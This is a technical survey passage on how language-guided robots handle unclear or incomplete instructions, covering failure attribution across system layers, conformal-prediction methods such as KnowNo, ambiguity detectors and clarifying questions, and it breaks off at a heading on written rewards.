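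Asking a clarifying question doesn't help if the model ignores instructions. When *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced every instruction with a generic command such as "do something", a version of π0 with an add-on meant to strengthen language guidance still completed 62.5% of the original tasks.

This makes tests that reword instructions hard to interpret. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that rewriting the instructions lowered ten models' scores by an average of 25 points, less than most changes to the scene did. They attribute the smaller drop to models ignoring the words rather than understanding them. A newer model in *RoboSeed* (2026) succeeded on 83.9% of the same rewritten instructions, but the score alone doesn't show whether the model understood the words or ignored them. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) adds that any single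 figure for language robustness depends heavily on how the testers changed the wording.

When a model does use the words of an instruction, a single word can determine whether it succeeds. Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, found that π0.5 succeeded every time with "switch on the stove" and 2% of the time with "switch on the hot plate". On another task, changing "plate" to "dish" lowered its success rate by 56 percentage points. These pairs came from a search for sensitive wordings, so they overstate the effect of an ordinary rewording. Deliberately convoluted phrasing cut success from 97% to 47% on tasks in the model's final round of training and made no measurable difference on other tasks. Watts and Cui suggest that the policy attends to language only where training has taught it to.

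A better language model inside the policy may not be enough to prevent failures on reworded instructions. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) traced such failures through the network and found that the language part still carried the right information about the task, but the part that generates movement mishandled it.

Watts and Cui's remedy is to have another model rewrite each instruction before the robot starts, following rules such as keeping "plate" and never using "dish". This raised π0's success by 16 to 27% in relative terms on tasks not used to write the rules. It also adds a step where choices can go unreported. If the user says "dish" and the table holds a plate and a bowl, the rewritten instruction may determine which one the robot takes, though a person can at least read that instruction.

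Newer policies follow instructions better. Ai and colleagues told π0.7 to put the dishes in the trash and the trash in the bin for dishes, the reverse of what its training data showed. It did far better than its predecessors, which tended to repeat the familiar task, so the approach doesn't make this failure inevitable. Success rates on unfamiliar tasks were still only 60–80%, compared with over 90% on many familiar ones.

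### Whether filters should stick to physical safety

One reply is that a safety filter should prevent hazards such as collisions and excessive force, and leave the user's intentions to other layers. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes systems divided in roughly this way, in which a fast loop corrects commands using geometry alone and a slower loop uses a language model to interpret rules.

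There is a good case for the division, because a filter has to respond within milliseconds and distances are easier to measure than intentions. A filter that depends on guesses about meaning can also block harmless motions, as Brunke and colleagues' 60% precision shows, and a robot that keeps refusing such motions is of little use.

Speed is a reason to keep the language model out of the fast control loop, but the loop can still use the model's conclusions. Brunke and colleagues asked GPT-4o about the scene and the object in the gripper, and the safety filter then worked with ordinary shapes and numbers. A physical limit can also change the result of the task, as when a robot brakes for a laptop and spills the coffee it is carrying.

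The reply also depends on some other layer handling the user's intentions, which an end-to-end policy may not have. *HazardArena* (2026) tested policies on pairs of matching scenes, one safe and one hazardous. Further training on the safe tasks alone made the policies better at those tasks and more likely to carry out the hazardous versions. Adding a vision-language model as a safety check helped only as far as that model could recognise the hazard.

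Physical safety is therefore a reasonable minimum for a filter to guarantee, as long as another component supplies the conditions about coffee and laptops and the filter reports its interventions. Reporting should be easy, because the filter has both the requested command and the one it passed on. Yang and colleagues' monitor already explains each rejected action in English, but it sends the explanation to the language model that plans the task, not to the user.

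## Tracing failures back to a layer

A robot might spill coffee on a laptop because the language model left out a condition, the vision software misjudged where the laptop was, or the gripper slipped, and the result looks the same in each case. To find the cause, an engineer needs a record of everything the layers passed on: the instruction, the account of the scene, the formal objective, the plan and the motor commands. The engineer then replaces one of these with a correct version, reruns everything after it, and checks whether the failure goes away.

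### The method applied to the mug

Suppose a user says, "Bring me the mug from the desk, quickly," and wants the full mug with the coffee still in it. The robot carries the right mug one metre but spills half the coffee. The figures below come from the earlier spill calculation, in which coffee reaches the rim at an acceleration of about 2.45 m/s².

| Layer | Choice | What the next layer received | Result of correcting only this choice |
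|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | "The mug" means `mug_2` | The name, with no sign that it was a guess | No change, because the guess was right |
| Language model | No condition about the coffee | Nothing | A limit of 2.45 m/s² keeps the coffee in |
| Cost template | Smoothness weight of 0.01 | The number, without its source | A weight of 0.1 keeps the coffee in |
| Optimiser | Accelerate at 4.8 m/s² | The planned motion | Nothing to correct, because this motion has the lowest cost |
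| Controller | Follow the planned motion | Motor commands | Closer tracking still spills the coffee |

Two corrections work on the original task, so the engineer has to vary the task to choose between them. Over four metres, a weight of 0.1 no longer prevents a spill, but the limit still does. The missing constraint is therefore the better explanation, since the new weight prevented the spill only in the original task.

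The test can also miss a faulty layer. If the gripper had tilted the mug as well, correcting either fault alone would still leave a spill, so the engineer would have to correct both at once to see any difference.

Chance also complicates tracing. *Agentic AI for Robot Control* (Lima, Vinci and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated agricultural robot that was not told how far to recharge its battery and chose 80%, 90% or 100% on different runs. If a task fails half the time, one success after a correction is weak evidence that the correction worked, but five in a row would happen by luck only about 3% of the time.

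The hardest part is getting the correct version to compare against. An engineer can check the vision software's output against the room and the controller's output against the plan, but only the user can confirm which mug they wanted.

### Published comparisons that work as replacement tests

In *M3P-R1*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to write optimisation programs for tasks such as flying a drone to a shelf and then reaching with its arm. As a control, they gave a language model expert-written modules for each skill, so it only had to choose the modules and the values connecting them, such as a meeting point for two robots. They also tested the planner PDDLStream, giving it a correct symbolic description of the task instead of the instruction.

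| System | Success, single skill | Success, combined skills |
|---|---|---|
| M3P-R1 | 91.7% | 80.9% |
| Expert modules connected by GPT-5.2 | 100% | 63.2% |
| Expert modules connected by Qwen3-8B | 100% | 55.6% |
| PDDLStream with correct symbolic input | 95.0% | 57.6% |

With correct modules, the failures on single skills disappeared. The failures on combined skills must come largely from the connections, because a meeting point that suits one robot can be out of reach for the other. PDDLStream did not have to interpret any language and still failed on 42% of the combined tasks, so better translation of the instruction would not have helped it.

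In an older study, *Learning to Learn Faster from Human Feedback with Language Model Predictive Control* (Liang, Xia and colleagues, 2024), 35 non-experts taught robots by chat, mostly in simulation. The language model, PaLM 2, wrote reward code, and the optimiser from Language to Rewards produced the movements. Fine-tuning PaLM 2 on successful conversations, while keeping the same optimiser, raised success on new tasks from 39.4% to 66.3%. A better language model could therefore prevent at least a quarter of all sessions from failing. The remaining failures are harder to assign to a layer, because the fine-tuned model also made mistakes.

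Users rated a response as good if the robot reacted correctly to their latest message. On new tasks, only 18.1% of the original model's responses after the opening instruction earned that rating, compared with 26.5% of the fine-tuned model's. Because users judged the robot's movements rather than the model's code, a bad rating could mean that the model had not acted on a correction, or that it had written suitable code and the optimiser had failed to find the motion.

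### What failure counts leave out

Most studies sort failures into categories instead of rerunning them. Sun and colleagues divided M3P-R1's failures in simulation as follows:

| Failure | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| The program did not run | 42% |
| It called the right function but approximated the space too coarsely or chose other poor settings | 30% |
| It called the wrong function | 18% |
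| It ran and produced a solution that missed the meaning | 10% |

The last category includes flying round the wrong side of an obstacle. The system solved 84.8% of tasks, so such errors affected only about 1.5% of all tasks. By contrast, most of GPT-4o's early planning problems were solvable but wrong.

The low figure comes from tasks in which people had checked that the data matched the instruction. One instruction even specifies that "the right side" of a television means the right side from the drone's view, a detail few users would add. Like *Planetarium*'s result, the figure doesn't cover incomplete instructions, so it doesn't show that specification errors are rare in ordinary use.

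Five of 40 trials on real robots failed, all for physical or geometric reasons. In one, a 3D scan showed a pitcher's handle as smaller than it was, so the arm hit it. In another, a drone drifted 0.7 metres from its planned position.

The distribution of failures varies greatly between systems. *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026) counts the first unrecovered error in each failed trial, over 150 trials per system. It compares π0.5, an end-to-end policy; TiPToP, which plans its movements; and Pigey, the paper's own system, which checks its results and tries again.

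| First unrecovered error | π0.5 | TiPToP | Pigey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or random object | 86 | 5 | 0 |
| Reasoning or planning | 38 | 65 | 0 |
| Grasping | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| Checker wrongly reported success | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| All failures | 125 | 77 | 4 |

Choosing the wrong object accounts for more than two thirds of π0.5's failures. That category combines specification and perception errors, since a policy may reach for the wrong object because it ignored the instruction or because it didn't recognise the right object. Pigey's result is impressive, but its two false reports of success show that a checking layer can add a kind of failure the other systems don't have.

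Some rules for attributing failures can't detect an unreported choice. *NovaPlan* (2026) describes a robot that generates videos of how a task might go and then extracts movements from them. Under its rule, a failure is attributed to the earliest stage whose output the next stage can't reliably use. If a distorted depth estimate leads to a useless path, for example, the failure counts against depth estimation. By this rule, object tracking failed in 20.0% of cases and depth estimation in 12.9%, while video generation never failed. But video generation counts as a failure only if none of the videos shows a feasible motion, so a clear, feasible video of the robot picking up the wrong mug would pass.

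Tracing a failure also depends on which categories are available. *Grasp-Then-Plan with Failure Attribution* (2026) trains a model to divide the probability of blame among a grasp unsuited to the task, a slipping grasp, and faulty planning or control, so a misread instruction has to be assigned to one of these causes. *RoboQuest* (2026) counts side effects, but one of its breakdowns combines them with execution failures, so a reader can't separate a dropped object from damage that nobody had thought to forbid.

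People can apply such categories consistently. In *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026), three reviewers labeled 30 failed episodes using the video, the planner's history and the simulator's record of every object, but without access to the system's configuration. Their majority label matched the original in 27 episodes. Such agreement shows that the labels are repeatable, but reviewers could all share the same wrong assumption about what a user wanted.

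### Late symptoms and well-formed mistakes

A robot often fails some time after the decision that caused the failure. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) tested coding agents that revise a robot's program after each failure. On a tool-hanging task, an agent that received feedback only on the whole attempt repeatedly blamed and rewrote the final reaching stage, and its program succeeded in 7% of held-out tests. Feedback after each skill helped agents find the earlier cause. Agents had little need for this detail when packing syringes, because a syringe lying outside the container made the error clear, and feedback on the whole attempt was enough for 90% success.

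More detailed feedback was not always better, because feedback on individual motions left out decisions that involved no movement, such as which object the vision software had identified. It could also miss the choice of a meaning for "the mug", which involves no movement either.

A robot's own explanation of a failure is not reliable evidence. Lima and colleagues had each robot skill return a status message or a short error report, because without one the language model may produce a plausible but incorrect cause.

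Scoring each stage separately can reveal errors that a format check misses. Sarathy, Fawn and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Integration into Robotic Architectures*, had small Llama 2 models turn spoken-style instructions into structured JSON containing the speaker's intent, an action and its objects. For actions not in the training data, the larger model's output was valid JSON 99.96% of the time but named the right action only 1.7% of the time. Listing the available actions in the prompt raised action accuracy to 22.9%.

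In an alternative design, the model simplified the sentence and a conventional parser with a fixed grammar interpreted it. The parser rejected nearly half of the larger model's sentences about new actions, which made those failures visible. But none of the sentences it accepted produced the right action name. These models are very old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. It is still worth measuring how often output is valid in form but wrong in content, and Sarathy and colleagues could do so only because their system kept the intermediate output.

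### How errors accumulate across dependent parts

A formal objective usually has several parts that depend on each other. In the system that Je-Gal and colleagues built to design training problems, for example, the variables depend on the objective and the reward depends on both. Let *p*ᵢ be the chance that part *i* is wrong when all the earlier parts are right. The chance that all *L* parts are right is then

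P(success) = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*_L)

The formula doesn't assume that errors are independent, because each *p*ᵢ already takes the earlier parts into account.

Now suppose the system checks and corrects its work in rounds. Let α be the chance that a round corrects a wrong part, and β the chance that it breaks a right one, for example while correcting something else. A part is wrong after a round if it was wrong and stayed wrong, or was right and broke:

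*p*(next) = (1 − α)*p* + β(1 − *p*)

Setting *p*(next) equal to *p* gives the level at which the error settles, β/(α + β). Je-Gal and colleagues state this as an upper bound, because they assume only that each round does at least this well.

With α = 0.8 and β = 0.1, the bound is 0.11. A part that starts with a 50% chance of being wrong falls to 15% after one round and 11.5% after two, and further rounds hardly help. With four parts at the bound, the chance that all are correct is 0.89⁴, or about 62%. Finding more errors by raising α to 0.9 would increase this only to 66%, while introducing fewer by halving β would increase it to 78%.

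Correction in practice can be less effective than in the example. In the audit of humanoid designs, checks corrected 130 of 204 violated checklist items and broke 30 of 216 satisfied ones. Treating these rates as α = 0.64 and β = 0.14 gives a bound of about 0.18 per item. This estimate is rough because items in the same design affect one another. Only 10 of the 60 checks removed every violation.

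The order of work also matters. When Je-Gal and colleagues generated the parts in parallel, with the checks still in place, nearly all of the designs for reaching and lifting ran, but none was valid. The researchers suggest that changing several parts at once increases β.

The bound is no help with an error that no check can detect, because α is then 0 and the upper limit on the chance of error, β/(α + β), is 100% for any positive β. Je-Gal and colleagues' derivation assumes that α is greater than 0. A missing constraint can easily violate that assumption, because a checklist that doesn't mention coffee won't prompt anyone to add a constraint about it. Suppose the four parts above depend on a fifth, the list of unstated conditions, which is incomplete 30% of the time. Overall success then falls from 62% to about 44%, and further rounds won't raise it.

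### Incidents with physical robots

Lima and colleagues describe a near miss that began with an open-ended instruction. A user told the team's mobile manipulator, a wheeled robot with an arm, to "pick any tool I can use to screw with". A screwdriver and a power drill were on the table. The language model, OpenAI's o3, chose the screwdriver because it was lighter, despite a warning in the prompt that it was harder to grasp. The planned motion would have driven the arm into the table, and the user pressed the emergency stop.

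After the user released the stop, the robot tried the screwdriver again. The user then asked for the drill, and the robot picked it up. This is roughly a replacement test, and it suggests that the choice of tool contributed to the near miss. But a grasp planner that avoided the table would also have prevented it. The instruction was for "any tool", so the robot was allowed to choose either one, and the user's preference emerged only after the stop.

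In another test, the instruction was to move all objects to one table. The robot included a bleach bottle that its prompt had not mentioned, and a cable on the arm pulled tight during the grasp and triggered the emergency stop. The immediate cause of the stop was hardware, and nothing in the account suggests that the user wanted to leave the bottle behind.

Both events happened in a laboratory. None of these studies documents an incomplete instruction causing an accident in everyday use, so they can't be used to estimate how often such accidents occur.

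Ordinary logs would probably not reveal specification errors, even if they are common. A log of the screwdriver incident might contain the chosen object, the arm's position and an emergency stop, which look like a grasping fault. A missing constraint leaves no entry, and a guessed value looks the same in the log as one the user requested. If the robot brings the wrong mug and the user fetches the other one, the log records a successful delivery.

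In *DeepInsight II*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2026) store events from every layer, including human interventions and emergency stops, in one trace. They use five labels for failures at the handoffs between layers, each linked to a specific repair. To identify a specification error, such a trace would also need the user's exact words, the alternatives the language model considered, and what the user later said they had wanted.

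## Detecting gaps by examining the instruction

A record of the alternatives a language model considered helps engineers after a failure, but a system can also use those alternatives before the robot moves. If several look plausible, the instruction probably leaves something unspecified, and the robot can ask for clarification. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, the best-known system of this kind.

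### How KnowNo decides to ask

KnowNo gives a language model the instruction, a description of the scene and a few examples. The model writes four different possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the software adds option E for anything not listed. The model then gets the list as a multiple-choice question, and the software reads the probability of each letter. Comparing the probabilities of whole sentences would work less well, because those probabilities depend heavily on sentence length.

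The raw probabilities can be badly off, so KnowNo corrects for this with *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that sets a threshold from past cases. Somebody collects *N* example situations and marks the correct option in each. If the model gave the correct option in example *i* a probability of *p*ᵢ, the example's score is

κᵢ = 1 − *p*ᵢ

A high score means that the model considered the right answer unlikely. For a permitted error rate ε, the method takes *q̂*, the ⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − ε)⌉/*N* quantile of the scores. In other words, it sorts the scores and picks number ⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ from the bottom, where the brackets mean rounding up. In a new situation, every option with a probability of at least 1 − *q̂* enters the *prediction set*. If the set contains one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the user to choose. The guarantee is

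P(the correct option is in the set) ≥ 1 − ε

Suppose there are 19 examples and the permitted error rate is 10%. Since (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18, *q̂* is the 18th smallest score. If that score is 0.7, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.3. When the user says "Bring me the mug", the model assigns a probability of 0.55 to mug A and 0.35 to mug B. The robot keeps both options, so it asks which mug the user wants. If the 18th smallest score were 0.6, the threshold would be 0.4, and the robot would fetch mug A without asking.

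The guarantee follows from how the scores rank. If the new situation comes from the same source as the 19 examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined order. It therefore has an 18/20, or 90%, chance of landing in the lowest 18 places, where the correct option clears the threshold. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, but a poor model gets a lower threshold, which leads to larger sets and more questions.

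The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets. With 19 examples, about one calibration set in a hundred would give a true rate below 70%. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples and tightened the threshold so the target would hold with 99% confidence. Labelling took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones. For multi-step tasks, they scored each example by its least probable correct step, which extends the guarantee to the whole sequence.

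### KnowNo's trials and what followed

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on real robots with PaLM 2, a Google language model. One robot sorted toy food by a simulated person's tastes, with a target of 75%. Another handled objects in an office kitchen, with a target of 85%. The "uncalibrated set" in the table adds options in order of probability until their probabilities sum to a fixed total, which the researchers tuned to match KnowNo's rate of correct plans.

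| Task | Method | Correct plan | Task completed | Trials with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Sorting food | Uncalibrated set | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Sorting food | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen | Uncalibrated set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

Asking questions helped, and calibration reduced how many the robot needed to ask. The kitchen robot completed fewer tasks than it planned correctly, because the guarantee assumes the robot can carry out whatever it chooses. When the researchers replaced PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5, which favoured the letters D and E, the rate of correct plans stayed at 87% but the question rate rose to 86%.

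Later systems kept the formula but changed what they calibrate. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses complete runs of a task to set the threshold for requesting help, so that execution failures count too. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) applies the same quantile to a vision-language model that checks a robot's proposed actions. Its score penalises leaving out any suitable option, which encourages the system to offer the user every plausible choice rather than guess.

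### Disagreement between repeated answers

KnowNo needs the model's probabilities, which are unavailable for some commercial models. *CLARA* (Park, Lim and colleagues, 2023) needs only the model's answers. It sends the same instruction 15 times, each time with a different selection of examples and a shuffled list of objects. A clear instruction should produce nearly the same answer every time, while "Pick a block" might produce the yellow block, then the red one, then the blue one. To measure this variation, the software represents each name as a list of numbers, with related words close together, and averages the distances between the answers.

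If the average exceeds a threshold, CLARA prompts the model to judge whether this robot could do the task at all. If the model answers no, CLARA treats the instruction as infeasible; if it answers yes, CLARA treats the instruction as ambiguous and the model writes a question for the user. CLARA correctly sorted 71.0% of more than 5,200 commands for cooking, cleaning and massage robots into clear, ambiguous and infeasible, compared with 53.2% when the same model was asked directly. In 18 set-ups with a real robot, its accuracy was 89%, and asking a question raised success on ambiguous commands by 28 percentage points.

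Park and colleagues set the threshold at the 80th percentile of the scores for clear commands, so the system flags about a fifth of clear commands by design. It still failed to flag "Cook something delicious for me", which scored 1.22 against a threshold of 1.24, and planned to heat bacon and bread. The distance between names is also a rough guide to how much a mix-up matters. "Salt" and "sugar" probably lie close together, but few people would want salt instead of sugar in their coffee.

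### Classifiers, ensembles and debates

Training a classifier on sentences takes less computation. *Integrating Disambiguation and User Preferences into Large Language Models* (Abugurain and Park, 2024) does this for navigation commands and reports 85% accuracy on 40 test sentences, half of them ambiguous. GPT-4 with a few examples reached 79%, and CLARA reached 53%, barely better than guessing. As with ClarifySTL's detectors, the classifier's score may be too high because the test sentences resembled the training data. GPT-4 had produced 135 of the 155 ambiguous sentences by rewording the other 20, and Abugurain and Park balanced the data by repeating ambiguous sentences before they picked the test items.

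The classifier also receives the sentence without the map, so it must classify "Go to the room" the same way whether the house has one room or five.

Davila, Colan and Hasegawa (2025), in *LLM-based ambiguity detection in natural language instructions for collaborative surgical robots*, gave the model some context, namely the robot's instruments and the procedure under way. Their system uses five different prompts, each of which rates an instruction's ambiguity from 0 to 10. One works through the instruction step by step, and the others look for unclear wording, missing context, incomplete procedures and danger to the patient. The system then compares the five ratings with those of labelled examples, using the score

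|*μ* − *μ*(class)| + 0.5*σ*²

where *μ* is the average rating, *μ*(class) is the average for clear or for ambiguous examples, and *σ*² is the variance among the five ratings. Suppose four prompts give a rating of 1 and the safety prompt gives 10. The average is only 2.8, which looks fairly clear, but the variance adds 8.1 to the score. The instruction then resembles neither class, and the system can label it uncertain and ask the surgeon about it.

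On 40 surgical instructions, the system was right 70% of the time with Llama 3.2 11B and 82.5% with Gemma 3 12B, both small open models. With either model, it caught only three of the five dangerously ambiguous instructions. The calibration set also had 40 instructions, and if they were the same 40, accuracy on new instructions would probably be lower.

Several models can also debate whether an instruction is ambiguous. In *Beyond Single Models* (Davila, Colan and Hasegawa, 2025), one small model proposed a question or declared the instruction clear, and two others agreed or objected, for up to five rounds. With Mistral-7B in the lead, detection of ambiguity rose from 28.3% alone to 76.7% with debate. With Gemma2-9B in the lead, it fell from 80.0% to 48.3%, so the best debate did worse than the best model alone. The debates took 22 to 28 seconds on average. All the test instructions were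 ambiguous, so a system that asked about every instruction would have got a perfect score.

### Searching the scene for a second match

Some systems check the scene for objects that match the request. *Scene Graph-Based Ambiguity Resolution in Robotic Task Planning* (Rana, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, SG-CoT. A vision-language model turns the camera image into a *scene graph*, which lists the objects, their properties and how they relate, such as a block being inside a bowl. The planning model then looks up what it needs in the graph. For example, when told to move the block in the red bowl, it searches for red bowls, finds two, looks up the contents of each, and asks whether the user means the yellow block or the blue one.

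Rana and colleagues ran 400 simulated trials, 100 for each of three kinds of gap and 100 with clear instructions. The table gives results with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Inner Monologue, a 2022 method, adds feedback from the scene and the user to the model's prompt.

| Gap | SG-CoT: detected / completed | Inner Monologue: detected / completed | CLARA: detected / completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two matching objects | 77% / 51% | 70% / 62% | 48% / 47% |
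| No matching object | 96% / 86% | 81% / 48% | 37% / 33% |
| Vague word, such as "something" | 99% / 98% | 95% / 93% | 70% / 60% |
| Overall, including clear instructions | 80% / 78% | 76% / 68% | 52% / 49% |

The case with two matching objects, the two-mug problem, was the hardest for SG-CoT to detect and to complete. Rana and colleagues explain that either object satisfies the instruction, so the model may take one. When the object is missing, the model has nothing to pick up and the gap is hard to overlook. A system is therefore most likely to miss a gap when it can make a choice without reporting it and continue the task.

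SG-CoT may also have trouble with clear instructions. If all four groups count equally in the overall figures, it responded correctly to only about 48% of the clear instructions, although it completed about 77% of those tasks. It could have asked needless questions and then completed the tasks, which would explain the difference, but the published results don't separate needless questions from other errors.

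### Gaps that produce no disagreement

Most of these methods can detect a gap only if the candidates differ on it. Suppose the user has told the robot to bring the full mug. KnowNo's options might now be to bring the full mug, the empty one, both or neither. If the model gives the first option a probability of 0.95, the robot proceeds without asking a question. No option mentions keeping the mug level, so the options don't differ on that missing constraint.

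Calibration doesn't fix this, because a person labelling the examples would mark "bring the full mug" as correct. Option E covers an action missing from the list, but here the right action is on the list and only a condition on it is missing. The guarantee can hold exactly even if the coffee spills. CLARA has the same problem because it compares the words that fill the slots in a command such as `pick_and_give`. If there is no slot for speed or tilt, 15 identical answers provide no information about either.

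An ambiguity in an instruction sometimes happens to expose a hazard. In an example from Ren and colleagues, a user tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. The two bowls give the model two options, so the robot asks which one the user means, and the user can rule out the metal bowl. If the metal bowl were the only one on the counter, every option might put it in the microwave.

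The guarantee also holds only on average, and only for situations like those in the calibration set. Suppose 80% of a household's instructions are clear and the robot's prediction set always contains the right option for those. The robot then meets a 90% target even if its prediction set omits the right option for half of the ambiguous instructions, since 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. If guests arrive and ambiguous instructions become more common, the rate drops below 90% and the guarantee no longer applies.

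An overconfident model can fail to ask even when the options differ. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) tested KnowNo on pairs of kitchen tasks, such as pouring coffee into "a ceramic mug" or "a mug" when there are several. With GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the system never asked a question. Calibration had lowered the threshold so far that it rounded to zero, but the competing options evidently scored even lower.

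The calibration may be only part of the problem. On clear tasks, KnowNo's sets with GPT-4 contained only 9% of the keywords for the intended action, while a simple prompt to the same model produced 69%. The correct action may often have been missing from the options or dropped during selection. The result shows how the method can fail, but because the models date from 2023, it doesn't show how often the method would fail today.

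Some newer evidence points the same way. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) found that agents answering questions about their surroundings relied more on the question's wording than on what they saw, and that larger models and better prompts brought only superficial gains. *CLARA* (2026), on an unrelated system with the same name, found that vision-language models without guidance tend to overestimate how well they can interpret vague commands. The related-work review in *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites a test in which all ten language models asked too few questions, a problem that worsened as conversations grew longer. It also cites evidence that software agents tend to invent missing values instead of asking for them.

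### How many questions are needless

A robot that asks about everything would catch every ambiguity, so a detection rate is informative only alongside the rate of questions about clear instructions. Ivanova and colleagues published both rates. They counted a question as necessary only when the answer depended on the user's preference. LofreeCP, listed in the table, is a form of conformal prediction that estimates uncertainty from repeated answers.

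| Detector and model | Test | Flagged when a question was needed | Flagged when the instruction was clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo, GPT-4 | *AmbiK* | 0% | 0% |
| KnowNo, Llama 3 8B | *AmbiK* | 50% | 52% |
| LofreeCP, GPT-4 | *AmbiK* | 18% | 22% |
| LofreeCP, Llama 2 7B | *AmbiK* | 99% | 100% |
| Surgical ensemble, Llama 3.2 11B | 40 surgical instructions | 80% | 40% |
| Surgical ensemble, Gemma 3 12B | 40 surgical instructions | 85% | 20% |

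In the four *AmbiK* rows, the detector was no more likely to flag an instruction that needed a clarifying question than one that didn't. The surgical ensemble could distinguish the two kinds of instruction, but with Llama it flagged 8 of 20 clear instructions.

KnowNo's own test tasks show a similar excess of questions. Ivanova and colleagues counted 170 of the 300 kitchen tasks as ambiguous. When they repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5, the system asked about 85% of the tasks, or 255. Even if it asked about every ambiguous task, it must also have asked about at least 85 of the 130 unambiguous ones.

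False alarms matter more in ordinary use than in these tests, because most everyday instructions are probably clear. Ivanova and colleagues cite a finding that clarifications make up about 11% of instruction-following interactions. Suppose 10 instructions in 100 need a question, and a detector performs like the surgical ensemble with Gemma. It would trigger 8.5 useful questions on average and 18 needless ones, about two thirds of the total. In the original test, where half the instructions were ambiguous, fewer than a fifth of the flagged instructions were clear.

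How often a system asks is also a poor measure of its judgement. *CLEAT* (2026) trained a text-based agent that asked about 85.6% of underspecified requests and decided correctly whether to ask in 83.95% of all cases. Other methods with similar asking rates differed substantially in accuracy. A badly chosen question can add turns to the conversation. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions* (Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh, 2026) points out that users give wrong or uncertain answers when a question is hard to answer, and the robot then has to ask again. The paper's system takes ease of answering into account and found the right object in 88.5% of tests on 120 scenes.

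These studies mostly measure the burden of asking in questions, turns and seconds. Park and colleagues say that some users may not want to give so much feedback, but didn't measure how users reacted.

### Settling a gap without asking

Many gaps don't require a clarifying question. Ivanova and colleagues judged that 58% of their ambiguous tasks called mainly for common sense or safety knowledge. For example, a robot told to toast bread should be able to work out that it needs the toaster.

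Other gaps can be filled with information from the speaker's surroundings and gestures. *Take That for Me* (Oyama, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that handles requests such as "Bring me that cup" when it can't see the speaker. It turns towards the voice, follows the direction of the person's pointing arm, and combines this with a map of known objects and the words of the request. In Japanese, the choice of demonstrative also indicates whether the object is near the speaker, near the listener or far from both. If several candidates remain, the robot asks at most one question. When the user was out of view, it did about twice as well as a version without sound localisation and questions, and when the user was visible, it did 1.3 times as well. If the answer still leaves more than one candidate, the robot takes the most probable object, again without reporting that it made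 a choice.

A robot can also investigate physically. *Interactive Planning Using Large Language Models for Partially Observable Robotic Tasks* (Sun, Jha and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot told to throw away the empty cup. The camera can't show which cup is empty, so the robot lifts them and compares their weights. This would work for the two mugs on the desk if the user had asked for the full one. Another robot may also have the missing information. In trials where two robots each saw only part of a table, SG-CoT let them question each other and completed 75% of tasks, compared with 59% for the next best method.

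Memory helps with private preferences. Abugurain and Park's system stores each preference the user states and doesn't ask about it again. PARAssist infers preferences from the jobs a person delegates. Aliasghari and Nejat tested it with the request "help me with the laundry" after the robot had watched videos of a user who avoided reaching high, bending down or lifting heavy things. At least one of its top two suggestions suited both the task and the user in nine of ten trials for reaching and all ten for both bending and lifting. Without the preference model, neither suggestion reflected the user's pattern in seven of ten trials for reaching and six for lifting.

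The results show that history can narrow down a request, but not how well this works for people with mixed habits, because the videos followed one clear pattern at a time and the researchers have not yet run a user study. PARAssist leaves the final choice to the user. It took about a minute on average to generate suggestions, so for a choice between two mugs, it would be quicker to ask whether the user meant the full one. Cutting the model's reasoning effort reduced the time to 20 to 24 seconds but made the suggestions less reliable.

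## Detecting gaps by comparing objectives and behaviour

Asking which mug the user means doesn't settle how the robot should carry it. KnowNo and similar methods compare options written in words, whereas other methods compare what the robot would do. These other methods keep several formal objectives that fit the instruction, look for a situation in which the objectives lead to different motions, and ask the user about that situation.

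### Two rewards on two desks

Suppose the robot has to carry the mug one metre across a desk, and two rewards fit the instruction. Reward A is −*L*, where *L* is the path length in metres. Reward B is −*L* − 0.5*n*, where *n* is 1 if the mug passes within 20 cm of the centre of a laptop and 0 otherwise.

The robot can go straight, or it can swing out by 30 cm at the halfway point, which makes the path 1.17 metres long. On the crowded desk, a laptop lies under the middle of the straight path. The detour passes about 26 cm from the laptop's centre.

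| Desk | Path | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Straight | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Empty | Detour | −1.17 | −1.17 |
| Crowded | Straight | −1.00 | −1.50 |
| Crowded | Detour | −1.17 | −1.17 |

On the empty desk, both rewards favour the straight path, so a user's approval of that path doesn't show which reward they want. On the crowded desk, A favours the straight path and B favours the detour. If the system starts with even odds and users pick the path they prefer nine times out of ten, one answer moves the odds to nine to one in favour of the reward that matches the chosen path. The user only chooses between two paths and never sees the 0.5.

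### The written reward as evidence

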